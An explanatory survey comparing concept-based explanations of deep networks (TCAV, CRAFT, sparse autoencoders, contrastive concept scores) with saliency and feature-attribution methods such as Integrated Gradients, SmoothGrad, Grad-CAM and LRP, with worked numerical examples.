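# Concept-based explanations of deep networks compared with saliency maps and feature attribution

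## Pixels, activations and concepts

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, governed by millions of numbers that are set by training on examples. A trained network can label a photograph, but it gives no reasons for the label. Two families of methods attempt to explain the output afterwards, without changing the network. *Feature attribution* gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to one output. For an image, colouring each pixel by its score produces a *saliency map*, also called an attribution map or heatmap. A *concept-based explanation* instead scores *concepts*, which are properties that people can recognise across many inputs, such as "striped" or "has a caption".

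People often want an explanation because they suspect that a network is right for the wrong reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow was a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. High accuracy on similar photographs does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those photographs too.

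### From pixels to a predicted class

In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) list the size of the data at each stage of their Inception network. Much of the work on concepts uses a version of this network, Inception v3. A photograph of a taxi enters the network as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The first layer slides 32 small patterns of weights across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The result is a grid of 149 by 149 positions with 32 numbers at each.

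Later layers do much the same to the previous layer's output, with a simple non-linear step in between, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. As the image passes through the network, the grid shrinks and the list of numbers at each position grows, to 17 by 17 positions with 768 numbers each and eventually to 8 by 8 positions with 2,048. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. Together they give a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per number.

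Near the end, the network collapses the 8 by 8 grid, leaving 2,048 activations for the whole image. The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these activations, called *logits*, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which here is "cab" if the network classifies the image correctly.

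Explanations usually concern the logit, the network's raw score for a class, rather than the probability, because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose a classifier gives logits of 4 for cab, 1 for zebra and 1 for cucumber. The probability of cab is 0.91. If the other two logits drop to 0, the probability of cab rises to 0.96, although its logit has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw class score when they generated images typical of a class. They used the same score for their saliency maps.

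### What a gradient measures

If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the cab logit by 0.002, the logit has changed by 0.2 per unit of red. For a small enough change, this ratio is the derivative of the logit with respect to that value. The *gradient* is the list of such derivatives, one for every number in the input. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes all 268,203 of them in one pass backwards through the layers from the logit, without changing each input number in turn.

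In a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the gradient is just the list of weights and is the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated it near one image by a linear formula,

score(image) ≈ w · image + b,

where w is the gradient at that image, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The approximation holds for small changes only. A large derivative tells the analyst that a slight change to the pixel would move the logit, which is a narrower statement than "this pixel caused the prediction".

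Gradients can be taken with respect to activations as well as pixels. The part of the network after any layer is a function that takes that layer's activations and returns logits, so the gradient of a logit has one derivative per activation. The gradient also gives the logit's rate of change when many activations move together, each by a set amount. These amounts define a *direction* in activation space. For a layer of any size, the rate of change along a direction is the sum of each derivative multiplied by the corresponding amount. For example, if a layer has two activations with derivatives 2 and −1, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the logit changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit of movement.

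### One photograph, two explanations

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) provides a useful test picture for comparing the two families of explanation, a photo of a cab with the word "cab" printed below it. A classifier trained on such pictures can get the answer from the vehicle, from the word (a shortcut), or from both.

A saliency map assigns a score to every pixel of this photo, 89,401 scores at the resolution above, and displays them as colour. It might show bright patches on the bonnet and windows and a fainter band over the letters. The map gives locations but does not name what the network responds to there, so the viewer has to infer it. The band over the letters could mean that the network responds to the word, to sharp black edges, or to something else in that strip of the image.

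To produce a concept explanation, someone first chooses concepts, such as "vehicle" and "caption", and collects example pictures of each, along with random pictures for contrast. For each concept, the method finds a direction in one layer that leads from the random examples towards the concept's examples, called the *concept activation vector* (CAV). The *TCAV score* (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which the class logit rises when the activations move slightly along the CAV. If the scores were 0.9 for "vehicle" and 0.3 for "caption", a small step towards "vehicle" would raise the cab logit in nine cab photos out of ten, and a small step towards "caption" would raise it in three out of ten. The scores don't show where in a photo either concept appears. They also won't reveal that the network depends on yellow paint if nobody chose yellow paint as a concept.

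The definition of a concept is rather loose. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human defines. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) concede that a precise definition is hard and list properties to aim for: examples of a concept should mean something on their own, resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and matter for predicting the class. The last property makes importance part of what a concept is. In TCAV, a concept can be recognisable and still not matter for the prediction, and users often want to find out whether it does.

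### Local and global explanations

An explanation is *local* if it covers one decision and *global* if it covers behaviour across a class or dataset. Saliency maps are local. TCAV scores are global only because their last step is a count over all images of a class. The derivative along "caption" for one photo is a local explanation that uses a concept, so the choice between local and global is separate from the choice between pixels and concepts.

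Kim and colleagues illustrate the limits of local explanations with saliency maps of two cats, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how much ears matter for the class "cat", a person would have to look through many such maps and form an impression. Global scores, in contrast, explain little about individual predictions. If a traffic camera mistakes a driver's car for a cab, a score that describes cab photos in general does little to explain why.

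### Faithful and plausible explanations

A map that neatly outlines the taxi will satisfy almost anyone, but it is wrong about the network if the logit depends on the caption. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it encourages unwarranted trust.

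An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon favour the explanations that look better and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

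Faithfulness can therefore only be tested indirectly, because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" in a form ready for comparison. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation simpler than the network loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Concept scores need this scrutiny as much as saliency maps do, and perhaps more, because a named concept is easy to mistake for the network's reason.

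### Why a direction can stand for a concept

A score for "caption" requires something inside the network that represents captions. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated ones. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) argued that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. Work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, suggested the same. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

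In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) base an argument for concepts as directions on how networks compute. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, which measures how far they extend along one direction. If "caption" is a direction, the next layer can therefore pick it out in a single step, whereas the network would need several layers to recover it from a more complicated form.

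A space with 2,048 axes has only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of axes. A layer could therefore represent many more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few of them are present at once and the network can tolerate some interference. Elhage and colleagues call this *superposition*, and it would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

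Still, it is an assumption that a given concept has a direction, and Elhage and colleagues themselves warn that it "isn't a trivial claim". This assumption is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about one feature at one location in one model, evaluated on one dataset.

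The choice of concept also matters, because an analyst who finds no direction may have tested the wrong concept. Their survey describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers had trouble reading from its activations whether a piece was black or white, but almost no trouble reading whether it was "mine" or "yours".

A linear classifier may detect "caption" in the activations even if no later layer uses it, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates detection with use. TCAV partly tests use by measuring how the logit responds to movement along the direction. But *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier can also separate captioned from uncaptioned pictures in a vision model when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose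 that concepts in the vision model DINOv2 are bounded regions around typical cases rather than directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. That seems about right, and it means that researchers need to check each concept in the layer where they want to use it.

### A short history

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers before applying them to deep image networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a decision as the local gradient of a class probability. In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues computed gradient maps for a deep network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each map required a single backward pass and no annotation beyond the image labels. Many variants followed, most of them designed to produce cleaner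 or better-founded scores for the same pixels.

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2017, arguing that pixel values do not correspond to the concepts people think in. Fel and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking "where" to asking "what". Users of CAVs had to think of each concept and gather examples of it. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues automated this step with ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and treats each group as a candidate concept.

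In the 2020s, the idea of superposition suggested searching for all the directions in a layer at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, traces much of this work to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The main tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on language model activations without concept labels, then worked out what each direction stood for.

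SAEs then spread to vision, where Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 directions from DINOv2. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, caution that an SAE can meet all its mathematical targets and still return directions that mean nothing to people. Concept-based methods and saliency maps have also begun to merge. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, find concepts for each class automatically, represent them as CAVs, and draw a separate saliency map to show where each concept appears in the image.

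## Choosing an explanation that fits the question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but users of AI systems also ask other kinds of questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) reports interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications and lists more than 50 questions that users ask. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) matches nine categories of such questions to forms of answer. A list of important features suits the question "why this output?". A user who wants a different output needs a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the input that would produce that output.

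For each of seven questions about an image classifier, the table lists what each family of explanations can show in principle. Testing is needed to determine whether a particular method does so in practice.

| Question | Saliency map | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Where in this image is the evidence? | A score for every pixel | No location, unless the method adds a map for each concept |
| What property of that region mattered? | The viewer has to guess | The property's name, if it is among the concepts |
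| Does a property matter across a whole class? | Only an impression from many maps | One score for the class |
| Why this class and not that one? | Possible, if the map explains the gap between two logits | Possible, on the same condition |
| What would change the output? | Pixels whose removal may change it | Concepts whose removal may change it |
| Does the network use a shortcut I suspect? | Visible if the shortcut has a place in the image | Testable with example pictures |
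| Does it use one I have not thought of? | An unexpected bright area may give it away | Only if the method finds concepts by itself |

### Where and what

A network trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The *CRAFT* paper, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, compares two explanations of this mistake. A heatmap from a standard attribution method marks the pixels that mattered, but doesn't show what they have to do with shovels. CRAFT, which extracts concepts from a network's activations without human labels, identifies the two most influential concepts and maps each one separately. They are "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers, so the network seems to have treated them as the most similar thing it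 had learned to recognize.

The concept names call for some caution because people choose them after CRAFT returns directions and example crops. Another person might label the same crops "grey ground" and "padded fabric", which would suggest a slightly different mistake. An engineer can still use the concepts to test, for example, whether the model also classifies images of other people in padded trousers as shovels.

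Radiologists seem to want both concept-based explanations and saliency maps. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Of these 46 people, 44 said they explain their diagnoses to colleagues using important imaging features. Asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of trainees chose a focus on relevant features. Visual heatmaps were among the other options respondents chose.

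In pathology, the features already have names, such as necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic figures (dividing cells). According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), clinicians can directly check an explanation that uses these terms, but somebody has to curate the concept labels first.

### When pixels are the better unit

When a model outputs "lung nodule," the radiologist needs to know where in the image to look. A saliency map can show this if it is accurate, whereas a score for the concept "nodule" would only repeat the label.

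In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a common method, with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings on chest X-rays. The map's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network, the same general type as Inception, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer, which processes the image as a set of patches. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

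The results also varied widely by finding. For the convolutional network, the map's peak was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lungs) in X-rays from Hanoi. A map that misses the lesion may still be faithful, since the network may have used evidence outside it, but the map is a poor guide for a doctor trying to find the lesion.

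Saliency maps also have an advantage when nobody has named the cue. They can highlight an odd mark left by one scanner without needing it in a list of concepts or a folder of example pictures. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) starts from pixels to explain a network that guesses where a photograph was taken. The useful clues could be almost anything in view, from road markings to roadside plants. The method takes the regions that an attribution map highlights, divides them into object-like pieces, and tests how well those pieces predict the location, so people can name the clues afterwards.

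Some properties, however, have no specific location in an image, such as the overall brightness or blur of an X-ray. If a classifier depends on one of them, every pixel carries part of the evidence, and there is no obvious way to show this on a saliency map. A concept score suits this case better because example pictures of "blurred" and "sharp" are easy to collect.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

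Suppose an engineer suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A TCAV score for "hospital tag" is more suitable here than a saliency map of one image, because the engineer is asking about the whole class.

The choice of images also matters. To explain a class, Fel and colleagues select images that the network assigns to it, rightly or wrongly, because looking at only correct cases can hide biases and failures. If the tag mostly causes false alarms, an analyst who looks only at true pneumonia cases could miss it.

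A saliency map can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected if someone looks at the right image and notices that the highlighted corner is odd. Methods that find concepts automatically can reveal the shortcut across a whole class at once, but a person still has to recognise what the example crops have in common.

### One class or a contrast

Someone who asks "Why is this a husky?" may want to know what makes the animal a dog, or what separates it from other breeds. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) argues that saliency maps usually don't specify which question they answer, so viewers can misread them. A map that highlights fur texture could explain "husky rather than Shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to "dog rather than cat".

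One taxonomy sorts saliency maps by reference frame and granularity. The *reference frame* is pointwise if the map gives evidence for one answer on its own, and contrastive if it gives evidence for one answer over another. The *granularity* is whether an answer is a single class, such as "husky", or a group of classes, such as "dog". "Why dog?" is a pointwise question about a group, and "why car and not truck?" is a contrastive question about two groups. A question can also mix granularities, as in "why a sports car and not another kind of car?".

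Most attribution methods can be adapted to any of these questions, because they explain a single number and the analyst can choose which. Writing f for a class's score, Elisha and colleagues use:

- f(husky) for "why husky?"
- f(husky) − f(Shih-tzu) for "why husky and not Shih-tzu?"
- the sum of f over all dog classes for "why dog?"
- the sum over one group minus the sum over another for "why car and not truck?"

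With a plain gradient map, the second formula removes general dog features and keeps those that distinguish the breeds. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a pixel that raises both logits equally gets a score of zero.

The version that compares one class with the rest of its group looks less satisfactory because it subtracts the sum of the other classes' scores. In the example group of ten cars, the nine other scores together count for far more than the sports car's score, so the map may mostly show evidence against the other cars. Subtracting the average of their scores would avoid this.

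Elisha and colleagues tested adapted maps by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the relevant scores moved as expected. Test scores were higher for whole groups than for distinctions within a group, and they take this as a sign that group-level explanations are easier to get right. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because each kind of question had its own formula for the test score. They did not test concept-based methods, and they propose future work on why a concept supports one class rather than another.

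### Dividing the gap between two logits

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) explain why a network predicts one class rather than another by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits among concepts. A concept gets a positive score if it favours the predicted class (the target) and a negative score if it favours the alternative (the foil).

The method first extracts ten concepts from images of the target class. Each concept is a direction in the last layer before the logits, and the method describes each image by how much of each concept it contains. It then applies integrated gradients, which attributes a logit to the concepts by adding up the logit's gradient as the concept amounts go from zero to their values in the image. Because the logits are weighted sums of this layer's activations, a concept's contribution to a logit is its amount multiplied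 by the logit's rate of change along the concept's direction.

Suppose that a photo of a beagle contains three concepts, with these invented contributions (leaving out the constants in the logits):

| Concept | Added to beagle logit | Added to foxhound logit | Contrastive importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hound coat | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| Long ears | 1.5 | 0.2 | +1.3 |
| Long legs | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
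| Total | 7.0 | 6.2 | +0.8 |

An ordinary importance score for "beagle" would rank the coat first. But the coat raises the foxhound logit almost as much, so it contributes little to the gap of 0.8. The ears contribute most. The legs count against the beagle here because they raise its logit slightly but raise the foxhound logit more. Visser and colleagues also report the two parts of each score separately, as P (the effect on the target's logit) and Q (the effect on the foil's logit with its sign reversed), with P + Q as the total. The coat has P = 5.0 and Q = −4.6, so it is strong evidence for both breeds. Its total of +0.4 alone would not distinguish it from a concept that hardly affects either logit.

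In a real comparison of beagles with English foxhounds, one of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative score, although it would have appeared as evidence for "beagle" in a list of important beagle concepts. Several others had large effects on both breeds' logits, but these partly cancelled out. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. This is a reasonable explanation of why the network confuses beagles with ridgebacks less often than with foxhounds.

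The scores can also be averaged over many images, but positive and negative scores can cancel out. A concept that favours beagles in half the photos and foxhounds in the other half would have an average score near zero, so Visser and colleagues also average the absolute values of the scores.

Visser and colleagues checked the rankings by removing the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary importance scores was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. The researchers trust the order and signs of the scores more than their exact sizes, because ten concepts reproduce the activations only roughly. The concepts also all come from images of the target class, so a feature found only on foxhounds may get no score.

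### Sets of concepts that settle the output

Testing concepts one at a time can mislead when any one of them is enough to produce the output. For example, a network might output "ship" if it detects either a harbour or open sea. If a photo contains both, erasing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so each looks unnecessary, even though erasing both changes the output.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a set that is enough to keep the prediction when every other concept is erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, so a set no longer qualifies if any concept is removed from it. In the imaginary case, "harbour" and "sea" are each an abductive explanation,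 and the two together form the only contrastive one. The prediction in a contrastive explanation may change to any other class, whereas Visser and colleagues choose the foil in advance.

The concepts come from a fixed vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, and the method finds a direction for each word using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction, and for some deer, "forest" was. Both words describe the surroundings rather than the object, so they are worth checking as possible shortcuts. For misclassified images, the same search can find concepts that correct the output when erased.

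A single image can have hundreds or thousands of these sets, too many to be a usable explanation. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which sets recur across images where the network behaves alike, such as all the cats it classifies correctly. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer sets covered every image.

Some of the sets are odd. One of the most common for ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". "Sausage" may stand for a long, rounded shape that the vocabulary has no better word for, or the word's direction may be a poor match for what the model represents.

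The method is more reliable for finding what would change the output (contrastive sets) than what is enough to produce it (abductive sets). To keep the search manageable, it assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. Canizales and colleagues prove that contrastive sets do not need this assumption. When they tested abductive sets by restoring random concepts, the prediction stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and the images. An abductive set is therefore enough when all other concepts are erased, but not always when some are restored.

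Even then, erasing "harbour" from a layer changes the network's activations, not the photograph, so it does not tell a photographer how to retake the picture. The photographer needs what Liao and Varshney recommend for people who want a different output, which is an altered input with as few changes as possible.

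## Computing a saliency map

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) broadly divides attribution methods into gradient-based methods, which use derivatives of the output, and perturbation-based methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. In the formulas below, x is the image, f(x) is the logit of the class to explain, xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the derivative of the logit with respect to xᵢ.

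### Plain gradients and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and their map shows the largest of the three, ignoring signs:

score(pixel) = max(|∂f/∂red|, |∂f/∂green|, |∂f/∂blue|)

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore scores 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object. Many do, but the maps also have bright specks in places that look irrelevant.

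*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. It is meant to measure how much a feature contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that feature. In a linear model, the product is exactly the feature's contribution, so a feature with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score.

The product of the gradient and the input also makes a sharper map, but the sharpness may come from the photograph rather than the network. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

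### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A logit may rise as evidence accumulates and then level off once there is enough. At that point the gradient is close to zero, although the evidence is what raised the logit. This is *saturation*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Let the input be x = 2 and the *reference input*, the "empty" input used for comparison, be x = 0. The output is 1 for the real input and 0 for the reference, so x accounts for the whole difference. But the function is flat, or saturated, at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) says that multiplying by the input can address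 saturation. It cannot help in this example because the gradient is zero.

*Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient over a straight path from the reference input x′ to the real input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½, so the attribution is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1.

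This equals f(2) − f(0) because Integrated Gradients satisfies *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the reference input. Completeness does not guarantee that this total is divided sensibly among the pixels.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. In the example, five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the difference in outputs and add steps if the two disagree.

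*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) handles saturation with less computation. Its method, DeepLIFT, passes differences from a reference back through the network instead of derivatives, and needs only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same scores, because derivatives depend only on the function.

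The straight path is a choice too, since any other path from the reference to the image would give scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a list of axioms that the straight path is the natural one. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. These arguments give a reason to prefer the map only to users who care about the axioms.

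### Choosing the reference input

The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) has an awkward consequence. If the reference is a black image, then xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every colour value of a black pixel, and its attribution is

0 × (average gradient) = 0

however strongly the network responds to that pixel. If the word "cab" under the taxi photo is in black letters on white paper, the strokes get no score at all, and any credit for the caption goes to the paper around them. A white reference reverses this, so that the strokes can score and the paper cannot.

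Gradient times input also assigns zero importance to any pixel whose colour is stored as zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero means black, the map will never highlight the ball. In many current systems, zero represents a different colour. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, subtract the standard ImageNet average from each colour channel before the image enters the network, so zero represents a medium grey.

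Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image with a class score near zero and no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions computed against that picture would partly reflect the alteration. A black image and random noise both meet the two conditions, though black may give cleaner edges. Neither is the single correct choice, so computing the map with two or three references helps show which bright areas appear in every map.

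### Reducing the specks

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the specks in gradient maps come from meaningless small-scale variation. They moved an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the derivatives for a single pixel still swung sharply. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over n copies of the image with different random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient(x + noise)

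The user chooses the amount of noise and the number of copies. Too little noise leaves the specks in place, and too much obscures the structure of the image. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, and they concede that the specks might accurately show what the network uses, in which case smoothing would make the map look better but be less accurate.

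The added noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, for example below the value for black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.6%.

*Guided Backpropagation* produces much sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to show what activates a neuron in networks without max-pooling, a common shrinking step that an earlier method relied on. Ordinary backpropagation passes a derivative back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the derivative if it is negative. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs of 1, 5 and −1, and the derivatives from the layer above were 3, −2 and 4. Ordinary backpropagation would pass back 3, −2 and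 0, while Guided Backpropagation would pass back 3, 0 and 0.

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer the gradient of the logit. Wang and colleagues add that the method cannot identify evidence against a class because it discards the negative values. More seriously, Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers.

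### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

A photo of a cat and a dog should give different maps for "cat" and "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps. Their method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the activations still form a grid but respond to larger features, such as parts of objects.

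Each position in the grid has many activations, and the grid of values for one of them is a *channel*. The Inception network has 2,048 channels on an 8 by 8 grid at this point. Writing Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of channel k at row i and column j, Grad-CAM computes

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

The weight αₖ measures how much the class logit depends on channel k. Suppose there are only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position with activations of 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A position with activations of 0 and 5 scores −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative areas probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without it. Because of the ReLU, a standard Grad-CAM map never shows evidence against the class.

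Each cell of the 8 by 8 grid covers a square about 37 pixels wide on the 299-pixel taxi photo. Software smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the photo, so the soft outline of the highlighted region comes from the enlargement rather than the method itself. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were less specific to the class.

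*Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to show fine detail within the right region. The result looks excellent, but the method fails the same random-weights test as Guided Backpropagation.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide the output itself among the pixels. Their method, LRP, starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back one layer at a time. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ gives each of its inputs i a share in proportion to what that input contributed:

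share of i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k, and the sum covers all of k's inputs. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, they receive 6 × 3/2 = 9 and 6 × (−1)/2 = −3, which still add up to 6. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it.

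The formula produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same neuron's shares would be 180 and −174. A common fix, the ε-rule, adds a small number ε to the denominator, with a matching sign. With ε = 1, the shares fall to about 16.4 and −15.8, but they add up to only about 0.5 instead of 6, so most of the relevance is lost.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same decision may differ. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the ε-rule to the final layer and a different rule to the convolutional layers. Adebayo and colleagues cite a result that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms.

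### Occlusion and SHAP

The simplest perturbation method is *occlusion*, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to find the parts of a scene that matter to a classifier. It slides a grey square across the image and records how far the output falls at each position:

score(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, and it works on the saturation example, since replacing 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1. The size of the square limits the detail in the map. The grey fill acts like a reference input, so a grey patch on grey tarmac changes very little.

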